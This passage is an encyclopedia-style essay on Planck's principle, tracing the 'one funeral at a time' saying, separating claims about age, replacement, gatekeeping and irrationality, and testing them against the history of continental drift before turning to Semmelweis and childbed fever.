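# Planck's principle and the resistance of established scientists to new theories

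## What Planck claimed and the separate claims made in his name

Planck's principle is the claim that new scientific theories prevail because their opponents die and newcomers take their places, not because anyone persuades the opponents. Later writers named it after Max Planck (1858–1947), the German physicist whose work on heat radiation in 1900 began quantum theory. Most people know the principle as "science advances one funeral at a time", but as far as anyone has found, Planck never wrote those words. Since the 1970s, historians, sociologists and economists have tested the principle, or something like it. Their results look more contradictory than they are because the saying has come to cover at least four different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

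### The remark and the quarrel behind it

Planck stated the idea at least twice. The famous version is in *A Scientific Autobiography*, a short memoir from the end of his life. He wrote there that a new truth wins not by convincing its opponents but because they eventually die "and a new generation grows up that is familiar with it."

In the other version, Planck says that opponents of an important innovation seldom change their minds ("it rarely happens that Saul becomes Paul"). Instead, they die out, and the young learn the idea from the start. MacTutor's *Max Planck*, a page of quotations from the University of St Andrews, credits this wording to the autobiography, but the memoir does not contain it. It most likely comes from a lecture on the origin and effects of scientific ideas that Planck gave to the Association of German Engineers in Berlin on 17 February 1933. The German text is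 in his collection *Vorträge und Erinnerungen* (1949), and an English version is in his *The New Science*. If the lecture is the source, the Saul version is the older of the two by more than ten years, and Planck already held the view when he began his memoirs.

Planck's German is milder than the English translation. Today in Science History's *Max Planck Quotes on Truth* prints the original sentence from the autobiography, which uses the verb *pflegt* to say that a new truth does not *usually* win by persuasion. The translator dropped the "usually". In the German, the opponents also fail to declare themselves corrected, which concerns public admission as much as belief. A scientist can start using a theory without announcing a change of mind, and anyone who counts only announcements will miss that person. In both versions, Planck described a tendency, which one celebrated convert does not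 refute.

In his memoir, Planck's remark closes his account of a dispute he fought in the 1890s about thermodynamics, the theory of heat and energy. A popular story says the remark was prompted by Einstein's refusal to accept quantum mechanics as a finished theory, but nothing in the memoir supports this. The memoir mentions Einstein once, a dozen pages after the remark, for relativity, a theory that Planck took up eagerly. Barondes's *Science Advances By Funerals* presents the saying alongside Planck's own discovery of 1900, which is closer in time to the dispute but is not the subject of the remark.

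The trouble had started with Planck's doctoral dissertation of 1879, on the second law of thermodynamics. In it he proposed a strict definition of "irreversible": a process is irreversible if nobody can completely undo it by any means without leaving some other lasting change. Planck (1943) recalled in *The history of the discovery of the physical quantum of action* that the dissertation made no impression on physicists. Hermann von Helmholtz had probably not read it. Gustav Kirchhoff had read it and rejected it, arguing that entropy (the quantity that measures the direction of natural processes) is defined through reversible processes and so should not be applied to irreversible ones. Rudolf Clausius, whose theory Planck was extending, did not answer his letters.

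Planck next came up against the school of "energetics" and its authorities, Wilhelm Ostwald, Georg Helm and Ernst Mach. The school held that heat passing from a hot body to a cold one was perfectly analogous to a weight sinking from a greater height to a smaller one. Planck thought the two processes were fundamentally different. In an ideal machine, a sinking weight can lift an equal weight back to the same height with no other change, but conducted heat cannot go back without some permanent change elsewhere. If the analogy held, irreversibility would be inessential to the second law, and there would be no absolute zero of temperature, since only differences in height matter. Planck believed he had a conclusive proof, but he could not get a hearing for it.

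Planck himself attributed the end of the dispute to the growing acceptance of atomic theory, not to the deaths of his opponents. Ludwig Boltzmann, who worked from the theory that gases consist of atoms, found a quantity he called *H* that steadily decreases in a gas. If the negative of *H* is taken as the entropy, it follows that entropy increases and that the process is irreversible. As physicists came to accept atomic theory, they also accepted Planck's distinction, and he called his own contribution to the fight superfluous. In the episode from which he drew his lesson, then, physicists changed their minds for reasons other than the ones he had offered. Younger physicists may have done so while older ones held out, but Planck gives no names or dates by which to check.

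The scientists we can check do not fit Planck's principle well. Boltzmann, who defended the new view, was nine years older than Ostwald, who opposed it. Ostwald accepted the reality of atoms in the 1909 edition of his chemistry textbook, citing recent experiments on ions and Brownian motion, and he lived until 1932. Mach probably never accepted that atoms were real.

Planck himself changed his mind about the atomic theory. In the 1890s he was indifferent to it, even somewhat hostile, because it turned the second law of thermodynamics into a law of probabilities that allows exceptions, and he thought the second law was as strict as the conservation of energy. His pupil Ernst Zermelo published an attack on a gap in Boltzmann's proof, with Planck's approval. In 1900, at the age of 42, Planck had a formula for heat radiation that matched the measurements, but he had no physical explanation for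 it. To find one, he used Boltzmann's idea, wrote entropy as *S* = *k* log *W*, where *W* is a probability, and arrived at the quantum. Boltzmann was friendlier to him afterwards.

The same memoir describes a second case of quick persuasion. Planck presented his radiation formula on 19 October 1900. Heinrich Rubens checked it against his own measurements that night and visited Planck the next morning to say that it fitted. Otto Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim at first thought they had found discrepancies, but they traced these to an error in calculation and withdrew their objections. This case may have differed from the heat dispute because a colleague could test the formula overnight, whereas Planck's argument about heat was a theoretical proof about what a concept means.

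### Samuelson, Kuhn and Blackmore

The wording about funerals comes from the economist Paul Samuelson. O'Toole (2017), in *Adage*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced "funeral by funeral" to Samuelson, who used it in 1975 and credited Planck. Samuelson used the phrase again in the 1976 edition of his textbook *Economics*, in a passage on the slow victory of Keynes's ideas, but there he attributed it to Thomas Kuhn. The phrase is not in the 1970 edition. Later writers changed it to "one funeral at a time" and attributed those words to Planck. *Cold Fusion at the DC Post*, a December 2004 message to the physics mailing list Phys-L, already presents them as a direct quotation.

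The meaning changed along with the wording. Spinney (2016), in the *Economist* article *In death, there is life*, wrote that Planck presumably meant that the death of a dominant figure frees others to make their case without offending established scientists, and perhaps redirects funding too. Chemistry World's *Science really does advance one funeral at a time, study suggests* likewise treated a study of fields that had lost a star, meaning a scientist in the top few per cent by funding, citations, patents or honours, as showing Planck right. But Planck's famous sentence is about belief. It describes opponents who stay unconvinced and mentions no dominant figure. The surrounding pages come closer to the later reading because they include grievances about power. Planck complained that nobody could be heard against the authority of Ostwald, Helm and Mach, and he believed that the Göttingen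 faculty had denied him first prize for an essay on energy because he had sided with Helmholtz against Göttingen's own professor of physics.

Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, did the most to spread the remark beyond physics, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). His central term was "paradigm", the shared theories, methods and examples that a field works with. A paradigm determines which problems deserve attention and what a good solution looks like, and students absorb it mostly by working through model problems, much less by learning explicit rules. In a revolution, one paradigm replaces another. Kuhn argued that no proof can force a defender of the old paradigm to accept the new one, because the two sides disagree partly about what a good solution is. He quoted Planck here, alongside a passage in which Darwin expected little from experienced naturalists and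 looked to the young.

Many readers overstated Kuhn's view by taking him to mean that science changes through generational turnover, and without reason. He thought that most scientists, including the older ones, can be won over in one way or another, a few at a time, until only scattered holdouts remain. He also thought that lifelong resistance doesn't break the rules of science, because confidence that the old paradigm will eventually solve its problems keeps people at detailed work long enough to discover where it fails. An obvious objection is that this excuses too much, since if a scientist may refuse for a lifetime and still count as reasonable, it is hard to see what unreasonable refusal would look like. Kuhn answered that someone who holds out after the whole profession has converted has in effect stopped being a scientist, but this criterion depends on how many scientists have converted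 and takes little account of the evidence.

By the late 1970s, Planck's recollection of one quarrel was being treated as a general law. John Blackmore, the biographer of Mach, questioned it in "Is Planck's 'Principle' True?" (1978), a three-page note in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. The note was too short to measure how often the principle holds, but the first attempt to count acceptance by age came out the same year. Case studies also continued. *Planck's principle and Jeans's conversion* (1991) concerns the English physicist James Jeans, who defended classical physics against Planck's quantum and explained away the bad fit with experiment by supposing that radiation never reaches true equilibrium. By 1914 he had changed his mind, and he wrote a report in favour of the quantum theory. Jeans was nineteen years younger than Planck, so his case shows that young scientists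 can lead the opposition to a new theory, and that opponents can change their minds with most of their careers still ahead of them.

### Four claims under one name

People who invoke Planck may be asserting any of the following.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Older scientists accept a new theory later than younger ones | Dates of acceptance that do not vary with age |
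| Replacement | A community changes mainly because members leave and newcomers think differently | A count in which most of the gain came from former opponents |
| Gatekeeping | Eminent incumbents keep rivals out of funding, journals or posts | Rivals who fare no better once the incumbent has gone |
| Irrationality | Opponents hold out against what the evidence warrants | Objections that were sound on what anyone knew at the time |

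Here, "incumbent" means a scientist of any age with an established position in a field. The claims often appear together, but none of them implies the rest, as four hypothetical fields will show.

In one field, scientists over fifty take two years longer than younger scientists to accept a theory, because they have more old results to check it against. Everyone accepts it within a decade, and no one obstructs anyone else. Of the four claims, only the one about age is true of this field.

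A new theory can spread through a field almost entirely by replacement even when age does not predict who accepts it. For example, scientists of every age might leave a high-turnover field for industry, and mid-career scientists from a neighbouring discipline who already use the new theory might fill the vacancies. Those who left never accepted the theory, and they had decent reasons, since the evidence was still balanced. The newcomers in this example have to be mid-career. If they were all fresh graduates, the accepters would be younger on average even if no individual's willingness to change declined with age. Anyone who surveys a field at a single moment could mistake that age difference for such a decline.

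Gatekeeping can also occur on its own. Suppose three eminent scientists in their early forties run the main grants committee and reject every proposal based on the new theory because they judge, honestly and defensibly, that other work deserves the money more. After their terms expire, the proposals are funded and the results convince the field's existing members, old and young alike, so acceptance doesn't depend on anyone dying. Irrationality can occur on its own too. Suppose a field ignores a strong result for five years because everyone, graduate students and professors alike, dislikes its author, then accepts it when a more popular colleague repeats the experiment. This case involves no age pattern, turnover or gatekeeping.

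The claim of irrationality is the hardest of the four to test, because it requires judging, without hindsight, what the evidence supported at the time. Kirchhoff's objection to Planck's dissertation was mistaken, but he gave reasons for it, so the mistake alone does not show that he was irrational. Nor does declining to use a theory show much about whether a scientist believes it, since a chemist three years from retirement who declines to learn a new theory may be making a sensible decision about time.

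The claims are also easy to confuse because a scientist's age, career age and eminence rise together in most careers. Career age is the number of years since first publication, and eminence is standing, which one can measure by citations, funding or honours. Eminence tends to grow with age partly because citations take time to collect. But the three differ in the cases of most interest. A physicist who moves into biology at fifty has a high career age but is still an outsider there, meaning someone who had published little or nothing in the subfield before entering it, and a star scientist may be only thirty-eight. Kuhn wrote that the inventors of new paradigms are almost always either very young or very new to the field, which leaves open whether youth has anything to do with it. If a study finds that seventy-year-old professors resist a theory, the cause could be their age, their long commitment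 to the older theory or their positions of authority, and one can't tell which by comparing scientists by age alone.

### Counting conversion and replacement

The replacement claim is closest to Planck's words. Replacement means that a community's view shifts because members leave and newcomers hold a different one. The share of scientists who accept a theory can therefore grow without conversion, which is when a scientist who rejected the theory comes to accept it. The example that follows is invented.

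A field has 100 members. At the start 10 accept a new theory and 90 reject it. Twenty years later 90 accept it and 10 reject it. In between, 30 opponents have retired or died, and 30 newcomers, all of whom accept the theory, have filled their places. None of the original 10 accepters has left. The gain to explain is 80, and the bookkeeping is

gain in accepters = conversions + accepting newcomers − accepters who left

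or 80 = conversions + 30 − 0. Conversion therefore accounts for 50 of the 80 and replacement for 30. From the opponents' side, of the original 90, 30 left unpersuaded, 50 changed their minds and 10 are still holding out. Someone who watched only the funerals would have seen 30 opponents go to their graves or their gardens without a word of concession, and would have found Planck's remark entirely borne out. Yet five-eighths of the change came from persuasion.

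The opening and closing figures alone could not have shown this. The number of supporters would also have risen from 10 to 90 if 80 opponents had left and 80 new supporters had joined, without anyone changing their mind. Telling the two histories apart requires following individual scientists.

Turnover does limit how fast replacement alone can change a field's opinion, though. If careers last forty years and the field's 100 members are spread evenly across them, 2.5 leave each year, or 50 in twenty years and about 12 in five. Even if every leaver were an opponent and every newcomer an accepter, replacement over twenty years could supply at most 50 of the 80 additional accepters needed to go from 10 to 90. If a field of fixed size makes that change in five years, most of it must come from members changing their minds, unless many are leaving for reasons other than retirement. Growth allows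 faster change. If 100 accepting newcomers join the original 100 members, the share of accepters rises from 10 per cent to 55 per cent even though nobody has left or changed their mind.

The division into 50 and 30 also slightly understates the effect of persuasion. Planck's new generation grows up familiar with the theory, but somebody has to teach it to them. If the teachers are converts, some of the change counted as replacement is an indirect result of conversion. The 30 newcomers might have entered as opponents if their professors had not changed their minds first.

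## Continental drift, rejected for about forty years and then accepted within a few

Continental drift is the idea that the continents have moved thousands of kilometres across the Earth's surface and are still moving. Alfred Wegener (1880–1930), a German meteorologist, proposed it in 1912. Most American geologists rejected it in the 1920s, and many Europeans doubted it. In the few years after 1966, most of the profession accepted it as part of plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of rigid plates that move relative to one another. These dates make a good test of the replacement claim, because almost all the original opponents could have left the profession within forty years but not within four.

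### Wegener's evidence and his mistakes

Most nineteenth-century geologists believed that the Earth was shrinking as it cooled. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess compared mountains to the wrinkles on a drying apple, and he thought that parts of old continents had collapsed to become ocean floor. This explained why the same fossils turn up on both sides of an ocean, since the land between had sunk. Oreskes's short history *Continental Drift* describes three problems that this theory faced by the early twentieth century. The Alps and the Appalachians contain far more folding than shrinkage could produce. Radioactivity supplies heat, so geologists could no longer assume that the Earth was steadily cooling. And gravity measurements showed that continents float on denser material (a condition called isostasy), so a continent cannot simply sink and become ocean floor.

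Fossils seemed to show that land had once connected the continents, but physics ruled out the sinking of a land bridge. In *Die Entstehung der Kontinente*, Wegener (1912) proposed that where others had assumed a sunken land bridge, a continent had split and the pieces had drifted apart. He expanded this lecture into a book in 1915 and revised it three times. An English translation of the third edition appeared in 1924.

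Wegener's evidence came from several sciences. The coasts of South America and Africa fit together, more closely along the edge of the shallow continental shelf than along the shoreline. Fossils of the extinct plant *Glossopteris* are found in India and across the southern continents, and those of the small reptile *Mesosaurus* are found only in southern Africa and South America. Folded mountains that break off at the South African coast resume near Buenos Aires. Wegener compared the continents to pieces of a torn newspaper whose edges match and whose lines of print continue across the tear.

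Wegener's best argument may have come from past climates. Roughly 300 million years ago, ice sheets covered parts of South America, southern Africa, Australia and India, while coal swamps grew in Europe and North America. If the continents had been in their present places, the ice would have had to reach into the tropics and cover lands separated by oceans. If those lands had been joined near the South Pole, a single ice cap could explain the evidence. Wegener also said what would refute him. His map put North America near the equator at that time, so true glacial deposits of that age there, such as geologists had reported near Boston, would contradict it. Later work ruled out these supposed counterexamples, according to Krill's *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969* (2011), a self-published and openly partisan history that reprints many of the original texts.

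Wegener was wrong about how the continents moved and how fast. He pictured them ploughing through the ocean floor, with mountains crumpling up along their leading edges. He suggested that they were driven by a slight force that pushes floating masses from the poles towards the equator, and by the tidal pull of the Sun and Moon. He concluded from old and new measurements of longitude that Greenland was moving away from Europe at about ten to thirty metres a year. Vine (1966), in *Spreading of the Ocean Floor*, put the average separation in that part of the Atlantic at about two centimetres a year, so Wegener's figure was at least hundreds of times too large, because the longitude measurements were not accurate enough.

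### Jeffreys and the New York symposium

In *The Earth* (1924), Harold Jeffreys (1891–1989), a Cambridge mathematician and geophysicist, made the most damaging physical objection to continental drift. He calculated that the forces Wegener proposed were far too weak to move continents. Wegener's supporters replied that a small force could move them if it acted for millions of years. Jeffreys answered that this would be true of a thick liquid, which flows under any force, but that a solid with real strength does not flow until the force exceeds a threshold, however long it acts. Earthquake waves travel through the rock beneath the continents as they would through a rigid solid, so Jeffreys thought the threshold was high.

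There was evidence that rock deep in the Earth could flow. Scandinavia has been rising since its ice sheet melted, which means that material deep below is flowing back. Rock can be rigid when an earthquake shakes it for seconds but soft under a load that lasts for thousands of years, much as pitch shatters under a hammer but slumps if left alone. But Scandinavia showed only vertical movement, caused by a known weight, and nobody had identified a comparable force acting sideways.

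The American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium on drift in New York in November 1926. Its organiser, the Dutch oil geologist Willem van Waterschoot van der Gracht, favoured the theory. Van Waterschoot van der Gracht, Willis and colleagues published the papers in 1928 as *Theory of Continental Drift*, with contributions from several Europeans who had probably not attended. Judging by the abstracts, which Krill reprints, seven of the fourteen contributors argued against drift, and all seven were American. Five were sympathetic, including Wegener, and two took positions in between.

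Their objections varied in quality. Chester Longwell of Yale pointed out that an ocean floor weak enough for a continent to push through should be too weak to crumple the continent's front edge into mountains. He was right, and no defence of ploughing continents could answer this objection. William Bowie of the US Coast and Geodetic Survey asked why the sea floor kept such pronounced relief if the material beneath the oceans had no strength. Charles Schuchert, also of Yale, objected that the two sides of the Atlantic shared about 5 per cent of their fossil species, when a single landmass should have produced 50 to 75 per cent. Other arguments were weaker. Longwell took three pages to show that Australia fits neatly into the Arabian Sea, in order to prove that matching coasts mean nothing. But the rocks there do not match, and Wegener had never relied on outlines alone. Bailey Willis of Stanford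 argued that the good fit counted against drift, because drift would have broken up the coasts by faulting.

Historians have often treated the 1926 symposium as the event that turned American opinion against continental drift. Robert Newman disputes this in *American Intransigence*, arguing that Americans had already discussed drift extensively and that the symposium papers did not justify rejecting every form of it.

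### Du Toit and Holmes

Drift had able defenders after 1928. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit (1878–1948) went to South America in 1923 to compare its rocks with those he had mapped at home, and published the comparison in 1927. His *Our Wandering Continents* (1937) collected the geological case at much greater length than Wegener had. Oreskes judges that it had little impact in North America, where Schuchert and Willis had offered an alternative to drift in 1933. They proposed that narrow strips of land, like the Isthmus of Panama, had joined the continents from time to time and later subsided, though the only evidence for these strips was the fossils they were meant to explain.

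Arthur Holmes (1890–1965), a British geologist and a leading authority on radioactive dating, offered a better mechanism for drift. In 1927, aged 37, he wrote to Longwell that he had come to drift "from a position of strong prejudice against such processes." He calculated that even if the rock beneath the crust had only 1/700 of the radioactivity of ordinary basalt, it would produce about 24 times as much heat each year as all volcanoes release. Holmes proposed that convection carries this heat out, as hot rock rises very slowly, spreads sideways under the crust, cools and sinks. Where a current rises beneath a continent and divides, it pulls the continent apart and new ocean floor forms in the gap. Old floor sinks ahead of the moving pieces. Removing 200 million years' heat in this way would require replacing about a third of all the ocean floor.

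Holmes offered the paper to Schuchert for the *American Journal of Science*, but Schuchert rejected it, and it came out in full in Glasgow in 1931. Krill describes the refusal as part of a campaign to keep the evidence from Americans, but his own material weakens the charge. Holmes published an account of convection in a Washington journal in 1933, and Longwell's 1939 textbook listed that article as further reading and printed a diagram of the currents, so American geologists could find the idea if they looked for it. Holmes himself regarded the idea as speculation that needed independent evidence.

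### Explanations of the rejection

Textbooks usually say that geologists rejected drift because it lacked a mechanism. Oreskes calls this false, because geologists argued seriously about mechanisms throughout the 1920s and many thought Holmes had found the answer. Her claim seems too strong. Van der Gracht, who was trying to help the theory, called the missing mechanism the most serious objection to it. Reginald Daly of Harvard, its best-known American supporter, wrote in 1926 that geologists were "going slow" because neither Wegener nor his American forerunner Frank Taylor had found the force. Forty years later, Vine still listed the lack of a plausible mechanism among the main stumbling blocks.

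A better test is the mechanism geologists had when they finally accepted drift, which was again convection. The American geologist Harry Hess revived it in a 1962 paper that he called "geopoetry", but nobody had observed convection in the mantle (the thick layer of rock between crust and core) any more directly than in Holmes's day. The papers of 1967 and 1968 that founded plate tectonics described each plate's motion as a rotation on a sphere, without explaining what caused it. Geologists today think a plate moves mainly because its sinking edge pulls the rest along. The driving force was therefore still an open question when geologists accepted drift. There was also a precedent, which van der Gracht mentioned in 1928. Geologists, including Albert Heim, at first a leading opponent, had accepted that huge sheets of rock slid over one another to build the Alps without knowing how.

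Holmes's and Hess's versions did solve part of the problem, because in them a continent rides along with the material beneath it and does not have to plough through the ocean floor. This answers Longwell's objection, but not Jeffreys's doubt that the mantle can flow. The lack of a mechanism is therefore a good explanation of why a careful geologist would have doubted Wegener in 1924, but a much weaker one of why Longwell was still unconvinced in 1958. He knew about convection, having printed the diagram (he dropped it from the next edition), yet one of his main objections was still the difficulty of moving a continent through the ocean floor.

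Oreskes, in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), argues instead that drift seemed to conflict with basic standards of practice in American geology. Her shorter history gives three such conflicts. Americans prized the "method of multiple working hypotheses", in which one collects observations and weighs several explanations before favouring any, and Wegener seemed to have chosen his answer and then looked for support. American surveyors had had great success with a version of isostasy in which the crust balances at a uniform depth and varies in density from place to place. Drift would squeeze the crust and thicken it in places, which that version did not allow. Finally, historical geologists used the present to interpret the past, for example by inferring a tropical climate from tropical-looking fossils. If the continents had been rearranged, these geologists could no longer treat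 the present as a reliable guide.

Contributors to the symposium did object to Wegener's method. Willis thought that his book read as if "written by an advocate", and Edward Berry of Johns Hopkins called the presentation unscientific. But Philip Lake, an Englishman, had made the same accusation in 1922, and reasoning from the present to the past was a British principle before it was an American one. It is also hard to believe that strict standards of evidence ruled out drift when the same community accepted the isthmuses of 1933, which Oreskes herself calls "patently ad hoc". Longwell admitted in 1928 that he and his colleagues were testing drift "with exceptional severity" because accepting it would mean discarding long-held theories. Whether such severity is reasonable depends on how much one should trust a theory before the new evidence arrives, a question for formal models. The reasons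 Oreskes describes probably explain why Americans demanded stronger evidence for drift than for other theories.

Wegener's outsider status mattered, but probably not much. Schuchert complained of a "stranger to the facts", and Berry said that Wegener obviously did not understand ancient climates. Had this been the main obstacle, the theory should have fared much better when du Toit, Holmes and Daly, all established geologists, argued for it, and in America it did not. The legend of Wegener as an outcast also needs correcting. The title page of Wegener (1922), *Die Entstehung der Kontinente und Ozeane*, lists him as an associate professor of meteorology at Hamburg, although NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* claims that ridicule kept him from a professorship at any German university until Graz, in Austria, took him in 1924. The same NASA page says that he smoked silently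 through the New York symposium, a story that Krill calls an embellishment.

Geography is more informative. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* describes American geologists as the most hostile and notes that few of them worked in the Southern Hemisphere, where much of the best evidence was. Most were not studying the questions that drift answered. Many southern geologists favoured the theory from early on, and Daly became interested after visiting South Africa in 1922. Alpine geologists had already seen rocks displaced sideways over great distances, which van der Gracht thought made Europeans more receptive. Jeffreys and Lake were European and opposed drift, but familiarity with the relevant rocks seems to predict a geologist's opinion at least as well as nationality does. Social pressure may have reinforced the difference. Krill quotes Gordon MacDonald, a geophysicist, who remembered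 his Harvard professors ignoring or ridiculing drift in the late 1940s, and John Dewey, a British geologist, who had heard that believers could not get jobs at North American universities. Dewey's account is hearsay, however, and Daly kept his post at Harvard despite his interest in drift.

### From magnetism in rocks to the profiles of 1966

The first new evidence came from magnetism. When lava cools, its iron minerals lock in the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which is nearly horizontal near the equator and dips more steeply towards the poles. If the field on average resembles that of a bar magnet, the dip *I* and the latitude *L* obey tan *I* = 2 tan *L*. A lava with a dip of 30 degrees must then have formed about 16 degrees from the equator. If it now lies at 52 degrees north, either the land or the pole has moved.

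In the 1950s two British groups, led by the physicists Patrick Blackett and Keith Runcorn, measured the magnetism of rocks from many periods. At first most geophysicists preferred to think the pole had moved. But if only the pole had moved, rocks on every continent would record the same path for it, and by the late 1950s results from India and Australia did not fit a single path, so the continents had to have moved relative to one another. Many geologists still doubted that old rocks kept a reliable magnetic record, and these results alone convinced only some of them.

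In a manuscript he circulated in 1959, Hess proposed that mantle rock rises at the mid-ocean ridges, forms new sea floor there and moves off to both sides, then sinks again at the deep ocean trenches. The floor should therefore be young, which would explain why so little sediment lies on it. Robert Dietz, another American, published a similar account in 1961 and called the process sea-floor spreading. There was still little data from the ocean floor to test it.

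In 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews, at Cambridge, devised a test of seafloor spreading based on the discovery that the Earth's magnetic field has reversed many times. As new seafloor cools at a ridge, it becomes magnetised in the direction of the field at that time, then moves away. If the theory was right, the seafloor should have parallel stripes magnetised alternately in the present direction and the opposite one. Lawrence Morley, a Canadian geophysicist, had the same idea independently, but two journals rejected his paper.

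Few people were convinced at first, and their doubts were reasonable. Vine later admitted that there had been "very little concrete evidence" for the idea and that in some ways it raised more problems than it solved. The best-known magnetic stripes, in the north-east Pacific, did not seem to run parallel to any ridge. Researchers could follow only the central stripe over the ridges from one ship's track to the next.

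The idea made predictions that could easily have failed. The stripes should run parallel to a ridge, and the pattern on one side should mirror the other. Their widths should match the dates of the reversals, which geologists had worked out from lavas on land. The last reversal was about 700,000 years ago, so at a ridge where the floor moves away at 4.5 centimetres a year on each side, the central stripe should extend 31.5 kilometres either way. At 1 centimetre a year, it should extend 7 kilometres.

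An aerial survey of the Reykjanes Ridge, south-west of Iceland, showed parallel magnetic stripes arranged symmetrically around the centre. The Juan de Fuca Ridge, off Vancouver Island, had the same pattern. In 1965 Vine and the Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson calculated a very erratic rate of spreading at Juan de Fuca, using a timetable that put the last magnetic reversal a million years ago. Geologists working on land then revised that date and discovered an extra, short reversal about 900,000 years ago, which also appeared in cores of deep-sea sediment. With the new timetable, the calculated rate became nearly steady, at 2.9 centimetres a year. Vine remarked that with more faith in the idea, he and Wilson could have predicted the extra reversal.

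The most striking evidence came from the research ship *Eltanin*, which crossed the ridge between the Pacific and Antarctica in 1965. Walter Pitman, a doctoral student at Columbia University's Lamont Geological Observatory, and his adviser James Heirtzler presented one magnetic profile to the American Geophysical Union in April 1966. *Magnetic Anomalies over the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge* (Pitman and Heirtzler, 1966) shows the profile together with its mirror image, and the two match in the smallest details. According to Malinverno, the symmetry was clear to nearly 500 kilometres from the ridge, compared with about 100 in Vine and Wilson's work. Pitman and Heirtzler then took the sequence of stripes inferred from this profile, compressed it by a factor of 4.5 and compared it with the Reykjanes Ridge, in another ocean. It fitted well, which one would not expect if local rock types had produced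 the pattern.

### Who changed their minds

Several prominent scientists who had opposed or doubted drift, or had assumed in their work that the continents were fixed, later accepted it. The dates below are approximate because scientists often change their minds before they say so in print.

| Scientist | Born | Earlier position | Accepted drift | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keith Runcorn | 1922 | The pole had moved, not the continents | 1956 | 33 |
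| Harry Hess | 1906 | Ocean basins are ancient and permanent | 1959 | 53 |
| J. Tuzo Wilson | 1908 | The Earth is contracting | About 1961 | 52 |
| Edward Bullard | 1907 | Doubtful | By 1963 | About 55 |
| Xavier Le Pichon | 1937 | Argued against sea-floor spreading | 1966 | About 29 |
| James Heirtzler | 1925 | Doubted the Vine–Matthews idea | 1966 | About 40 |
| Maurice Ewing | 1906 | Opposed | About 1967, with reservations | About 61 |
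| Marshall Kay | 1904 | Explained mountains with fixed continents | By 1967 | 62 |
| Chester Longwell | 1887 | Opposed from the 1920s | 1969, grudgingly | 81 |

Most of them were established scientists over fifty. Ewing directed the observatory where Pitman and Heirtzler worked. Wilson had defended contraction, but in *A possible origin of the Hawaiian Islands* (1963) he used convection currents to explain why the volcanoes in the Hawaiian chain get progressively older. In the 1969 edition of his textbook, Longwell conceded that the supporters of drift "may have been right" but for the wrong reasons.

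Jeffreys never accepted drift. He was still publishing against it in 1976, at about 85, arguing from the way rocks absorb vibrations that the mantle could not convect. Vladimir Beloussov (1907–1990), the leading Soviet authority on the subject, never accepted it either. Some opponents were younger. Arthur Meyerhoff, an American petroleum geologist born in 1928, also never changed his mind, and MacDonald was in his mid-thirties when he argued that the deep structure of the continents ruled out drift. These examples show only that there were converts and holdouts at every age. We need surveys, such as those by Peter Messeri and John Stewart, to learn whether older geologists were slower on average to accept drift.

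Krill reaches the opposite conclusion from a list of 130 scientists whom he classes by their publications. Among more than 60 opponents of drift, he finds only one, Amadeus Grabau, who later published in its favour. The list cannot support his conclusion. He took many of the names from du Toit's 1937 book, and the list includes publications from 1960 or later for only five of the opponents, so most had died or turned to other subjects before the decisive evidence existed. It also omits Hess, Wilson, Bullard and Ewing, and does not count Longwell's concession, which Krill quotes elsewhere. He does usefully point out, partly from his own experience of a mistaken interpretation, that scientists who find they were wrong often just stop writing about the subject.

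Drift gained acceptance after 1966 mainly because geologists changed their minds. Retirement and death could have replaced only a small part of the profession by 1970. The preceding forty years are even harder to reconcile with Planck's principle, because much of the profession was replaced and drift still did not gain favour. Of the seven Americans who argued against Wegener in the 1928 volume, only Longwell was still alive in 1966. Their successors had learned from them, or from their textbooks, that the continents do not move. A new generation grows up familiar with whatever its teachers believe, and few teachers in the United States believed in drift until the late 1950s.

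Newcomers mattered more in producing the evidence. Vine was 27 when his 1966 paper appeared, and Pitman was 34 when he presented the *Eltanin* profile. Marine geophysics had also grown rapidly since the Second World War, with money from the US Office of Naval Research, and drew in people trained in physics who had never taken a side on drift. Those who accepted drift from the start count as replacements, so conversion accounts for somewhat less of the change than its speed suggests.

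## Other rejected discoveries, and what case histories cannot show

Besides continental drift, writers who invoke Planck usually cite Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands before attending births; the bacterium that causes most stomach ulcers; and quasicrystals, solids whose atoms form an ordered pattern that never repeats. In each case experts rejected something true, but only Semmelweis's idea took so long to be accepted that deaths and retirements could explain most of the change in opinion.

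### Semmelweis and childbed fever

Semmelweis (1818–1865), a Hungarian doctor, became an assistant in the maternity department of the Vienna General Hospital in 1846. Childbed fever, an infection that follows delivery, was killing hundreds of mothers there. Doctors and medical students staffed the department's First Clinic, and midwives and their pupils staffed the Second. The day a woman arrived determined which clinic she went to. In *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025) call this almost a randomised trial, because nothing about the women decided where they gave birth.

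The First Clinic was far deadlier than the Second, and Semmelweis tested one explanation after another. A government commission had blamed foreigners, poor ventilation and dirty linen, according to *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times*. Semmelweis had women in the First Clinic give birth on their sides, as they did in the Second, and asked the priest to stop ringing his bell on the way to the dying. Neither change helped. Then in 1847 the pathologist Jakob Kolletschka died after a cut to his finger during an autopsy, and his body showed the same damage as the dead mothers'. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying "cadaveric matter" from the dissecting room on their hands. In May or June he made everyone wash in chlorine solution before entering the First Clinic.

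| Period | Deaths, First Clinic | Deaths, Second Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1841–46 | 9.9% | 3.9% |
| January–May 1847, before washing | 7.8% | about 1% (whole of 1847) |
| June–December 1847, with washing | 3.0% | as above |
| 1848, with washing | 1.3% | 1.3% |

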